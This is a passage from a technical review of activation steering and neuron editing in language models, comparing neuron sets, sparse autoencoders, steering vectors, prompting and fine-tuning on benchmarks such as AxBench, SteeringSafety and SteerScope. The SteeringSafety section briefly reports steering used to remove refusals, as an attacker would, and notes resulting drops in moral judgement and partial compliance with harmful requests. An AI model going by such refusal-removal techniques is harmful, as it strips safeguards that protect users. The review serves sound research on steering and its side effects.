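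The procedure could produce imprecise descriptions even for a meaningful neuron. It uses only the ten strongest positive activations, but an edit that multiplies activations also changes the many weaker and negative ones. GPT-4o-mini can also find a plausible theme that fits the ten excerpts but not other text. Han and colleagues checked the descriptions by reading them. A stricter test would have another model use each description to predict which new excerpts activate the neuron.

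### Detecting a value and promoting it

Even a perfect description of the text that activates a neuron might have little to do with the value. Han and colleagues select neurons by their output vectors, but which text activates a neuron depends on its input vectors, and the two need not match. A neuron can become active on text about immunology and still push the residual stream slightly towards benevolence.

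Knowing what activates a neuron still helps predict where an edit will have the most effect. If an experimenter multiplies the immunology neuron's activation by 7, the largest changes should appear in medical text, so that is a good place to look for side effects. A constant steering vector makes the same change everywhere, so it provides no similar clue about where to look.

But a vector can be easier to interpret than the neurons that contribute to it. Han and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens. The prompted vector for benevolence promotes "kindness", "compassion" and "caring", which describe the value more clearly than the vector's three leading neurons do. The trained-in vectors were less clear. For example, the one for self-direction promotes "specific", "data" and "development". This check used only the model's last layer,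 while the steering took place mostly in the middle layers.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) measures how often units that detect something clearly also have a readable output, in models built to have readable units. Each unit combines two detectors with values between 0 and 1, and training pushes each detector to be clearly on or off. In the trained model, 78% of the feed-forward detectors were decisive and sensitive to context, but only about half of them had outputs that decoded to a recognisable category of words. The concepts without clear words were mostly abstract and spread over many units, while features tied to particular tokens could be held in single units.

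Values are abstract concepts, so ordinary models may spread them across many units too. Oskin also found that this spread depends on training. Adding a penalty on units that are active together reduced one concept from 562 units to a single editable unit, with no loss of quality. Standard models are trained without this penalty, so there is no guarantee that a value in them can be edited through a single neuron.

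### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Mismatches like those in these descriptions are expected under superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. Amplifying a neuron strengthens every feature it helps represent, so amplifying the security neuron that responds to overflowing and overcooking would also affect the model's responses about recipes. The harm may be small if the features rarely occur together and the edited model is used only for questions about security, but a permanent edit remains active when the model is asked about recipes.

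A dense steering vector can also overlap with unrelated features, but the experimenter can subtract the unwanted component from the vector, much as Pan and colleagues did.

Sparse autoencoders are the most common response to superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal state x as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

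Here f lists the strengths of the features, ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and x̂ is the reconstructed state. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and adding it to the stream steers the model towards that feature. Because the network has to rebuild the state it detected, a feature's input and output are more closely tied than a neuron's.

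However, the features are not part of the original model, and training the autoencoder again can produce different ones. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened without it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

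The cause was a few extremely large activations, which put most of the variation in the model's state along one direction. Sparse features can be combined in many ways to build that direction, and each run found a different combination. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 6% of the top 50 features recurred across runs, compared with 87% and 92% in two Gemma 2 models, where the direction was less dominant. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Across all features, only 44% to 68% recurred after this correction.

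Ordinary neurons avoid this problem because they are fixed parts of the model. They also turn out to be a more efficient basis than many researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons and autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement, for example whether Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They kept a chosen set of units active, set the others to their average activation, and computed

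faithfulness = [m(chosen set) − m(no units)] / [m(whole model) − m(no units)]

where m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. A faithfulness of 1 means that the chosen units alone reproduce the whole model's preference. About 200 neurons came close to this, and features from autoencoders needed circuits of about the same size.

Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the layer's output, after the neurons' contributions have been added together. Circuits of these coordinates needed about 100 times as many units. The rest of the gap closed when Arora and colleagues estimated each unit's influence with a better method.

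A small circuit can still be hard for people to understand. In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, so these descriptions captured something the model used. But this account leaves out the other 234 neurons, 91% of the circuit. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

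Their descriptions came from a more demanding process than the one Han and colleagues used. For each neuron, an earlier project had generated 20 candidate descriptions and kept the one from which a model could best predict the neuron's activations. The tasks were also simpler because each question had one correct word, whereas an answer that favours security can take many forms. There is no similar evidence that a few hundred neurons account for such answers.

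### Whether interpretable units steer better

Experimenters could choose neurons by reading their descriptions if neurons with clear meanings also had strong effects. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether clear meanings and strong effects go together in sparse autoencoders. They trained 90 autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 9B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

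Each autoencoder received an interpretability score and a steering score. The interpretability score was based on how accurately a language model could use a feature's description to predict which new texts activate the feature. The steering score, from 0 to 2, was the harmonic mean of a judge model's ratings on whether steered answers contained the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

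The autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. If there were no ties, the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders and disappeared or reversed among the least sparse.

Wang and colleagues then chose features by their effect on the output. They amplified one feature at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens rose or fell. The features that caused the largest changes steered the model much better.

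| Average steering score (maximum 2) | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| An earlier method based on output | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that the link with interpretability vanished after this selection, with a correlation of −0.069. But that is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection, not the steering score afterwards. It shows that more interpretable autoencoders did not benefit more from choosing better features, but their selected features could still have steered better in absolute terms.

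The study compared averages for whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether an interpretable feature steers better than one that is hard to interpret in the same autoencoder. It also tested general concepts instead of values, and features instead of neurons. Han and colleagues' data would allow a closer test, in which researchers score each neuron's description on new text, edit the well-described and poorly described neurons separately at a matched strength along the value direction, and compare the questionnaire gains.

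## How few neurons are enough to change an answer

Studies of values edit large sets of neurons, such as about 1,800 in ValueLocate and 6,900 in NeVA. Much smaller sets can change a model's answer when only one word is correct or the model chooses between two answers. Most of the evidence for this comes from factual and language tasks, but one study covers moral judgements.

### Small edits to moral judgements

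Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, compared steering whole layers with steering a few units in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used 284 pairs of unfinished sentences that differ by a few words but call for opposite judgements, such as "Lying to save lives is morally…" and "Lying to save face is morally…". Many of the pairs reword others, so the set contains fewer than 284 independent cases.

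The study measures the model's judgement by comparing logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words:

m = logit(permissive word) − logit(restrictive word)

Permissive words include "acceptable" and restrictive ones include "wrong". The effect of steering is the change in m. To decide how large a change should count, Liga and Yu also steered neutral prompts, such as ones about the weather, and measured the change there. They set the threshold at 0.078, the 95th percentile of the changes on neutral prompts.

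For each pair, the steering vector at a layer was the difference between the layer's outputs for the two sentences. At the best strength tried, steering ten layers at once moved m past the threshold in the expected direction for 57 of the 284 pairs (20.1%). Slightly weaker steering did so for only 3.5%.

The researchers then steered only the coordinates that differed most between the two sentences, in two late layers.

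| Units per layer | Pairs that "flip" | Pairs that reverse when the sign is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The paper calls these units neurons, but its formulas define them as coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output. Each coordinate combines contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer.

A "flip" in this table also means only that m moved by more than 0.039, half the threshold for whole layers, and not that the model changed its answer. An increase of 0.039 multiplies the odds of the permissive word by e^0.039, or 1.04, which would raise its probability against the restrictive word from 50% to 51%. The unedited model apparently preferred the permissive word in 253 of the 284 pairs. Steering whole layers raised this to 278, a net change of 25 answers. Liga and Yu do not report how many answers changed when they steered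 only a few units.

They suggest that small sets do better because concentrating the edit avoids cancellation between layers. A simpler explanation is that the edits to small sets were stronger. By the published formulas, steering ten layers changes each layer's output by a vector of length 1.2σ/√10 = 0.38σ, where σ is the standard deviation of that output's coordinates. Steering five units adds 1.2σ to each, a vector of length 1.2σ × √5 = 2.7σ. The edit to five units is about seven times as large in each layer.

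The researchers also chose the sign of each unit's push separately for every pair, trying a small push and reversing it if m moved the wrong way. This step makes it unsurprising that almost every pair moved in the intended direction, or that reversing the sign reversed the effect. They did not test random units for comparison. The study shows that a few coordinates can shift a moral judgement slightly, but not that they can overturn one.

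### Choosing units together

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that editing a small set of units can be enough to change an answer. Its method, DSI, edits the outputs of attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. Each unit is one coordinate of one head's output, and Llama 3.2 3B has 86,016 of them. These units are not feed-forward neurons, so the results may not carry over to methods such as NeVA.

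DSI finds the units for a task in four steps:

1. Run the model on prompts that contain ten worked examples of the task and on prompts that contain none. For each unit i, compute dᵢ, the difference in average activation between the two.
2. Estimate how much adding dᵢ to the unit's activation aᵢ would raise the logit f of the correct answer: eᵢ ≈ (∂f/∂aᵢ) × dᵢ. This is a first-order estimate, which assumes that f responds in a straight line.
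3. Start with the n units that have the largest estimates.
4. Adjust each unit's strength sᵢ to make the correct answers more likely, recalculating the gradient after each adjustment. Units can enter or leave the set, but no more than n can have a strength other than zero.

The final edit adds sᵢdᵢ to each selected unit. The fourth step is needed because the effect of one edit can depend on the others. Suppose a model's output is the product of two activations, both copied from an earlier activation of 3, which gives 3 × 3 = 9. Adding 1 to the earlier activation gives 4 × 4 = 16, a gain of 7. Adding 1 only to the second copy gives 3 × 4 = 12, a gain of 3. Making both edits gives 4 × 5 = 20, a gain of 11, although the separate gains add up to 10.

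First-order estimates at the starting point give gains of 6 and 3, or 9 in total. If the experimenter makes the second edit first and then recalculates, the estimate for the first edit rises to 7, closer to its actual gain, which is now 8. Transformers contain many such products, in attention layers and gated neurons.

Ernst and colleagues illustrate the problem with English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2 3B. Even some of the 16 units with the highest estimates lowered the logit of the correct answer when edited alone. When the researchers edited pairs of units from different layers, the best result required a different strength for each unit.

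### Results on twelve tasks

The 12 tasks include naming a country's capital, putting a verb into the past tense and picking the fruit from a list that also has two animals. None of them involves values. The prompt contains the answer in six of the tasks but not in the other six. The researchers used half of the items to find the units, then tested the edited models on the other half without worked examples. The table gives average accuracy.

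| Tasks | Model | No edit | Dense vector, best layer | 64 units ranked singly, one strength | 64 units chosen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not in prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 57% | 66% | 89% |
| Answer not in prompt | Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 33% | 53% | 87% |
| Answer not in prompt | Gemma 3 4B | 1% | – | 72% | 86% |
| Answer in prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 63% | 73% | 98% |
| Answer in prompt | Qwen 3 8B | 3% | 43% | 65% | 98% |
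| Answer in prompt | Gemma 3 4B | 12% | – | 74% | 96% |

Sixty-four units are less than 0.1% of the units available in each of the three models. In Qwen 3 8B, editing 4 to 32 units was enough to produce the right behaviour on a range of tasks, and the edited model often did as well as the unedited model with ten worked examples in its prompt.

The dense vectors are function vectors, which add up the average outputs of attention heads that matter for such tasks. Ernst and colleagues optimised DSI's strengths, but not the dense vectors, for correct answers, so DSI's lead may come from the training as much as from the small number of units. Comparing versions of DSI better isolates the effect of the number of units. Average accuracy was only 1 to 3 points higher when DSI could edit 2,560 to 4,096 units, depending on the model, than when it could edit 64.

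Choosing units together helped most with small sets. It beat ranking them individually by an average of 25 points with 64 units and 10 points with the larger sets. But the individual ranking also used the same strength for every unit, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better units and how much from better strengths.

Sets of fewer than 64 units were also clearly more accurate when they could be spread over several layers. With 64 or more, DSI could find effective edits within a single layer. That layer was always a third of the way through the model, but DSI mostly chose units from middle and later layers when it wasn't restricted to one, so a better choice of layer might have reduced the gap.

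### Minimum sets of feed-forward neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested neurons in the feed-forward layers and found less interaction between them. The experiment used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the model has to identify Simba to reach the right answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character's name. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Replacing 12 random neurons from the same layers did not have this effect in any case.

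Because there were only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 possible subsets. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons, with a median of four in Qwen3-1.7B and two in the Llama and Gemma models.

The neurons' effects were mostly additive. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted strongly, though groups typically had about 20% less effect than the sum of their members' individual effects. Yavuz chose neurons largely for their individual effects, which could leave out those that matter only in combination and may explain the apparent conflict with the interactions that Ernst and colleagues found. Another possible reason is that Yavuz copied activations from a real run of the model, while DSI can multiply a unit's change by any strength, and a first-order estimate is less reliable for larger changes.

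In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly favored the right answer and in 4 of the 13 where it favored it more strongly, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. A minimum set size therefore partly measures how close the model already was to giving another answer.

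Redundancy can also make important neurons look unimportant. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They switched off almost all the other neurons in the same six layers, then removed neurons from the group and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes.

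| Neurons kept from the group of six | KL divergence from the unedited model |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Four, without the two most important | 0.65 |
| Three, without the three most important | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Ranking these neurons by switching them off one at a time would make each appear to do almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions, then testing them as a group. They found thousands of such groups in the model, mostly for common phrases, formatting, grammar and suppressing particular words. None of their eight categories is for values. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The researchers caution that failing to find a group for a behaviour doesn't show that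 none exists.

### When editing more units makes the result worse

Steering a smaller set of units can work better than steering a larger set that includes harmful ones. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026; not the team behind *PERSONA*) tested this in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* with coordinates of attention-head and feed-forward outputs. They steered a single attention head in Llama 2 7B Chat while the model answered yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 70.5% without steering, 73.7% when they steered all 128 coordinates of the head and 74.5% when they steered only the best one. Some other coordinates lowered accuracy. Because they picked the best coordinate from the 32 they tried, part of its 0.8-point lead over the whole head could be luck.

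The full method, AUSteer, ranks coordinates by how consistently their values are higher, or lower, for correct answers than for wrong ones. On COPA, a test of cause-and-effect reasoning, the same model's accuracy depended heavily on the number of coordinates steered.

| Coordinates steered | Accuracy on COPA |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Fewer than 100 | 82.8% |
| 200 | 77.2% |
| 500 | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 70.8% |
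| 10,000 | 70.4% |

Steering at most 100 coordinates with AUSteer beat the strongest method that steers whole blocks, based on average scores across five reasoning and mathematics tests. Using the better version of AUSteer for each model, the margin was 1.9 points in both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B and 2.4 points in Qwen3-8B.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, report large effects on aggression from editing what they call a few neurons. They are not the team that studied toxicity in GPT-2. They compared neuron activity on aggressive and peaceful text, selected the neurons whose activity was most skewed toward one or the other, and either switched them off or set them to their average activation on aggressive text. The table shows the share of aggressive answers to questions designed to provoke them.

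| Model | Unedited | Highest after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 15% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1% | 5% |

"A few" here means 1 to 10% of the neurons, and 1% of a single layer in Qwen2.5-7B is about 190 neurons. The table shows the most extreme result among many combinations of layers, edits and set sizes. Typical effects were smaller, and in Llama the average over edits that covered all layers was 7%, slightly below the unedited model. In most models, aggression peaked at an intermediate share of edited neurons, then fell or levelled off as more were edited.

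*SEDATE* (2026) uses a small set of aggression neurons partly as a detector. It monitors neurons that respond to aggression in several languages, and their activity determines whether the method leaves the text alone, intervenes or refuses. When it intervenes, it suppresses these neurons and also adds a dense steering vector.

A small edit can still affect unrelated abilities. In *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026), multiplying the activations of 15 arithmetic neurons in an early layer by 2.5 lowered the fluency of the model's poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying poetry neurons in a later layer did not noticeably affect arithmetic. The early edit could influence every later layer, including those used for poetry, while most of the arithmetic was complete before the layer where the poetry neurons were amplified.

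### Ranking neurons singly and giving them one strength

NeVA ranks neurons one at a time and edits them all with the same strength. Its ranking is based only on each neuron's direct effect on the residual stream, although later layers can weaken or reverse that effect. DSI's first-order estimates approximately account for later layers, but its top-ranked units still included some that lowered the correct answer's score. NeVA's selection therefore probably includes neurons that work against the target value. Researchers could test this by editing small groups of the selected neurons separately, then drop any group that lowers the control success rate.

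Using the same strength for every unit may reduce the effect less than the results for 64 units suggest. In Gemma 2 9B, AUSteer raised average accuracy by 5.8 points, and giving every selected coordinate the same strength reduced that gain by only 0.9 points. DSI's advantage from choosing neurons together was also smaller for sets of thousands, the size NeVA uses. For steering values, choosing neurons together might therefore mainly reduce the number needed, rather than strengthen the effect.

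It is unknown how far that number could fall. The 12 tasks require one correct token, but a value has to influence many choices over a long answer. On the open-ended AxBench benchmark, DSI's performance held with 1,024 units but began to drop with fewer. Joint selection also needs example answers to optimise for, which makes it more like fine-tuning. If the example answers all recommend achievement in an enthusiastic tone, the optimiser may pick neurons for enthusiasm.

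### From one changed answer to a changed value

A changed answer to one question is weak evidence of a changed value, because a value affects answers to many questions. Suppose a model prefers "wrong" to "acceptable" by 0.02 logits on one dilemma and by 3 on another. An edit that adds 0.04 logits to "acceptable" on both dilemmas changes the first answer but only narrows the gap on the second to 2.96.

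An edit that changes a value should also work on questions that the researchers didn't use to choose the neurons. Yavuz's sets of neurons worked on rewordings of the original question but barely affected other questions. A set typically lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 150 to 190% of its starting size on the original question, enough to reverse it, but by only 9 to 18% on other questions. Liga and Yu chose new units for every pair of sentences, so their results don't show whether the same units would work on other sentences. DSI's units worked on new items, which shows that a small set can control a general rule such as "translate into French", but weighing one value against others varies more from case to case than following such a rule.

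Even when an edit also works on new questions, this doesn't show that the edited neurons represent the relevant content. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero while the model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. This lowered its preference for the right answer by 27%, and by 24% on new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons produced nearly the same activations for every question, so they were evidently supplying something that all the answers needed, and they showed no sign of carrying information about a particular city.

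The same could be true of neurons that seem to control a value, and a comparison with random neurons would not reveal the problem. A stricter control would copy the activations of the supposed security neurons from answers that express achievement. If these activations increased the expression of security as much as those from security answers did, the neurons would be doing something more general, such as making the model take sides.

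Su and colleagues come closest to showing that a small set of neurons can affect a value. They edited 10 to 50 neurons, and editing the same neurons worked across many open-ended questions. However, their only control was editing random neurons.

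## Steering, prompting and fine-tuning on shared benchmarks

Researchers who propose a method also choose which methods to compare it with and their settings, which may be why ConVA did better against CAA in its own study than in NeVA's. Benchmarks built for wider use reduce this problem by giving many methods the same tasks and training data. None of the benchmarks below includes NeVA, ValueLocate or any other edit to feed-forward neurons. The most similar methods tested are DSI and AUSteer, which edit small sets of coordinates in the outputs of attention heads or layers. Much of the evidence also comes from Gemma 2, a 2024 model family.

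### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. They drew 500 concepts for each of four model layers from published descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that contain it, and the model to be steered supplied 72 ordinary answers. Gemma 2 2B and 9B then responded to everyday instructions under each method. A judge model gave every response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and combined them:

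score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of the three is 0

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. The researchers used five instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and five others to test it.

The table gives steering scores at layer 20 and their average over all layers tested. The last column shows how well each method detects a concept in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

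| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank change to the internal state) | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.714 | – | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
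| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest, and its lead was much larger in the 9-billion-parameter model. The simple steering vectors used in most studies of values scored far below both prompting and fine-tuning.

Probes detected concepts as well as differences of averages did, but steered less than half as well. This gap is wider than the one Han and colleagues found for values, and it strengthens the case for testing NeVA with differences of averages in place of its probes.

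However, AxBench measures something narrower than a value. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench for using concepts that are often too fine-grained and test prompts that are sampled at random rather than designed for each concept. For example, one AxBench concept is "references to security-related terms". A recipe that mentions passwords could score well on it, whereas a model that holds security as a value would choose the safer option when safety competes with something else.

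### How later methods changed the ranking

Several later methods narrowed the gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained interventions on comparisons between answers, much as preference-based fine-tuning does. In Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, their method, RePS, beat earlier interventions trained only to imitate example answers, but not prompting. It had an advantage over prompting in suppressing concepts, because it withstood jailbreak prompts that defeated a prompt-based ban.

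In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because it relied on poor feature descriptions. They relabelled features with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. With these labels, features in Gemma 2 9B scored close to AxBench's published LoRA result on several forums. However, the LoRA result was measured on AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier. Prompting also still scored higher than feature steering. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. They also found that an autoencoder's sparsity made little difference to steering, whereas Wang and colleagues had found the link between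 interpretability and steering strongest in the sparsest autoencoders.

A method that learns from prompts eventually overtook them on AxBench's own score. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, train a steering vector to imitate what a prompt does inside the model, with a gate that sets its strength separately for each token. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, report that the version applied at every layer, A-PSR, scores above prompting both overall and on the presence of the concept. (They are not the team behind NeVA.)

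The results for sparse sets of units are mixed. Ernst and colleagues found that DSI performed about as well as recent dense methods on AxBench when it could edit 3,584 units in Gemma 2 9B, the same as the number of coordinates in the model's residual stream. With 64 units, it still matched some dense baselines. AUSteer did much worse in tests by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, where it raised the overall score in Gemma 2 2B by less than 0.1.

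Training probably explains much of this difference, since DSI optimises its edit on example answers and AUSteer does not. Among the dense methods, trained interventions also generally had better trade-offs than vectors computed from averages. NeVA trains its probes but does not optimise the edit for its effect on the text, so it resembles AUSteer more than DSI in this respect.

The overlap among the units DSI selects is also a reason to expect side effects. When DSI selected 256 units for each of 150 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets. These common units therefore made up at least a quarter of the average set. Ernst and colleagues suggest that they help coordinate the expression of concepts in general. If edits for different values overlapped as much, a gain in one value could partly come from units that are not specific to it.

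### Persona vectors

In July 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which apply the difference of averages to character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The method, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, needs only a written description of the trait. The model answers questions with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to avoid it, and the vector v is the difference between its average internal states in the two sets of answers. The PERSONA vectors that matched fine-tuning on the Big Five use this procedure.

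The same direction can show what fine-tuning has done to a model. If h_before and h_after are the average states on the same prompts before and after training, the movement along the trait direction is

shift = (h_after − h_before) · v / ‖v‖

A shift towards sycophancy would be a warning even if the training data had nothing to do with sycophancy. An engineer could respond by subtracting the sycophancy vector whenever the model runs, or by adding it during training and removing it afterwards. While the vector supplies the trait, the training data push the weights less in that direction.

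A fixed vector is a fairly weak way to use this information. Heyman and Vandeputte compared several kinds of vector on the persona-vector traits, at strengths that gave equally coherent text. The table shows how strongly Llama 3.1 8B expressed the traits on average, at a coherence score of 80 and at the higher coherence that a prompt achieved.

| Steering at one layer | Coherence of 80 | Coherence of a prompt |
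|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, constant strength | 49.8 | 30.2 |
| Trained vector, constant strength | 87.9 | 51.1 |
| Trained vector, strength set for each token | 99.1 | 76.5 |

Training the vector helped most at the lower standard. At the higher standard, varying the strength from token to token added another 25 points. Neuron edits that multiply activations also vary from token to token, but they aren't trained to vary in the way that least harms the text.

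Vectors also work less reliably outside the setting that produced them. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) covers 36 vectors extracted from prompts designed to bring out a style. Their effects dropped significantly when the model summarised text or wrote emails. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits and made the text less coherent with every method tried. Tests of value edits mostly use dilemmas that put the value directly at stake, so a high control success rate may overstate the effect on ordinary tasks.

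The procedure fails for some traits because the model does not display them, which leaves no examples to average. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a vector taken from a related, fine-tuned version of the model sometimes works instead. It also finds that steering mainly amplifies departures from a model's defaults, and that two traits interfere destructively only when both depart from those defaults.

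### Side effects on behaviour that nobody targeted

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured how steering affects behaviour outside its target. They used five direction-based methods, including CAA, on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The targets were refusal (which they removed, as an attacker would), two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of social bias. They then tested the steered models on 18 datasets covering nine areas, from reasoning to moral judgement. The benchmark does not compare steering with prompting, fine-tuning or neuron editing.

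They measure success as the share of the remaining room for improvement that a method gains, so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 50%. For side effects, they use the typical size of the changes in all the other datasets:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

If three other scores change by +10, −10 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is √(200/3) ≈ 8.2 points. Entanglement counts falls as much as rises, whereas the value-leakage measure excludes falls.

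Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2%. Social behaviour and normative judgement changed most, by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Social behaviour, which includes sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, deteriorated by 76% in the worst case. Removing refusals lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

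This pattern makes MMLU weaker evidence about value edits. NeVA lowers the MMLU score by half a point, but it could change sycophancy or political views much more, and testing the other nine Schwartz values would not necessarily reveal those changes.

Siu and colleagues tried two ways to limit side effects. By default, they rejected any steering setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled. They then replaced the filter with a gate that steers only when the model's internal state on a prompt resembles its state on the target prompts. For refusal, the gate kept the extra effectiveness and brought side effects almost back to their level with the filter.

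The gate failed for bias because the test prompts resembled ordinary instructions so closely that the gate applied steering when it should not have. Steering values could cause the same problem, since everyday requests for advice often involve values. Gating also can't remove side effects on prompts where steering is wanted. Even with the gate, steering Llama against one kind of hallucination made it more biased, less moral in its judgements and partly compliant with harmful requests.

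Yang, Jiang and colleagues extend the comparison to prompting and fine-tuning with SteerScope, a benchmark of 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its damage score averages eleven measures, including MMLU, mathematics, instruction-following, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. A score of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by an average of a tenth of their possible range. In the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2, with a damage score of 0.12.

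No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. Prompting was therefore unbeaten, but it is not the best choice for everyone, because A-PSR has a stronger effect, though it does more damage. Prompting's position hardly depends on how the measures are weighted. When the researchers drew a million sets of weights at random, prompting stayed unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them, and in about 90% when a few measures carried most of the weight.

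The next table shows some of the results for Gemma 2 2B. The first three columns give changes for English prompts on a scale from 0 to 2. Retention is the improvement in the overall score for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, divided by the improvement for English ones.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
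| One-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

In other languages, most methods still produced the concept about as strongly, but the text became less relevant and less fluent. The difference-of-averages vector kept its full gain in concept strength (0.31), but its loss of fluency more than doubled, to 0.58. A test that checks only whether the concept appears would not detect these losses.

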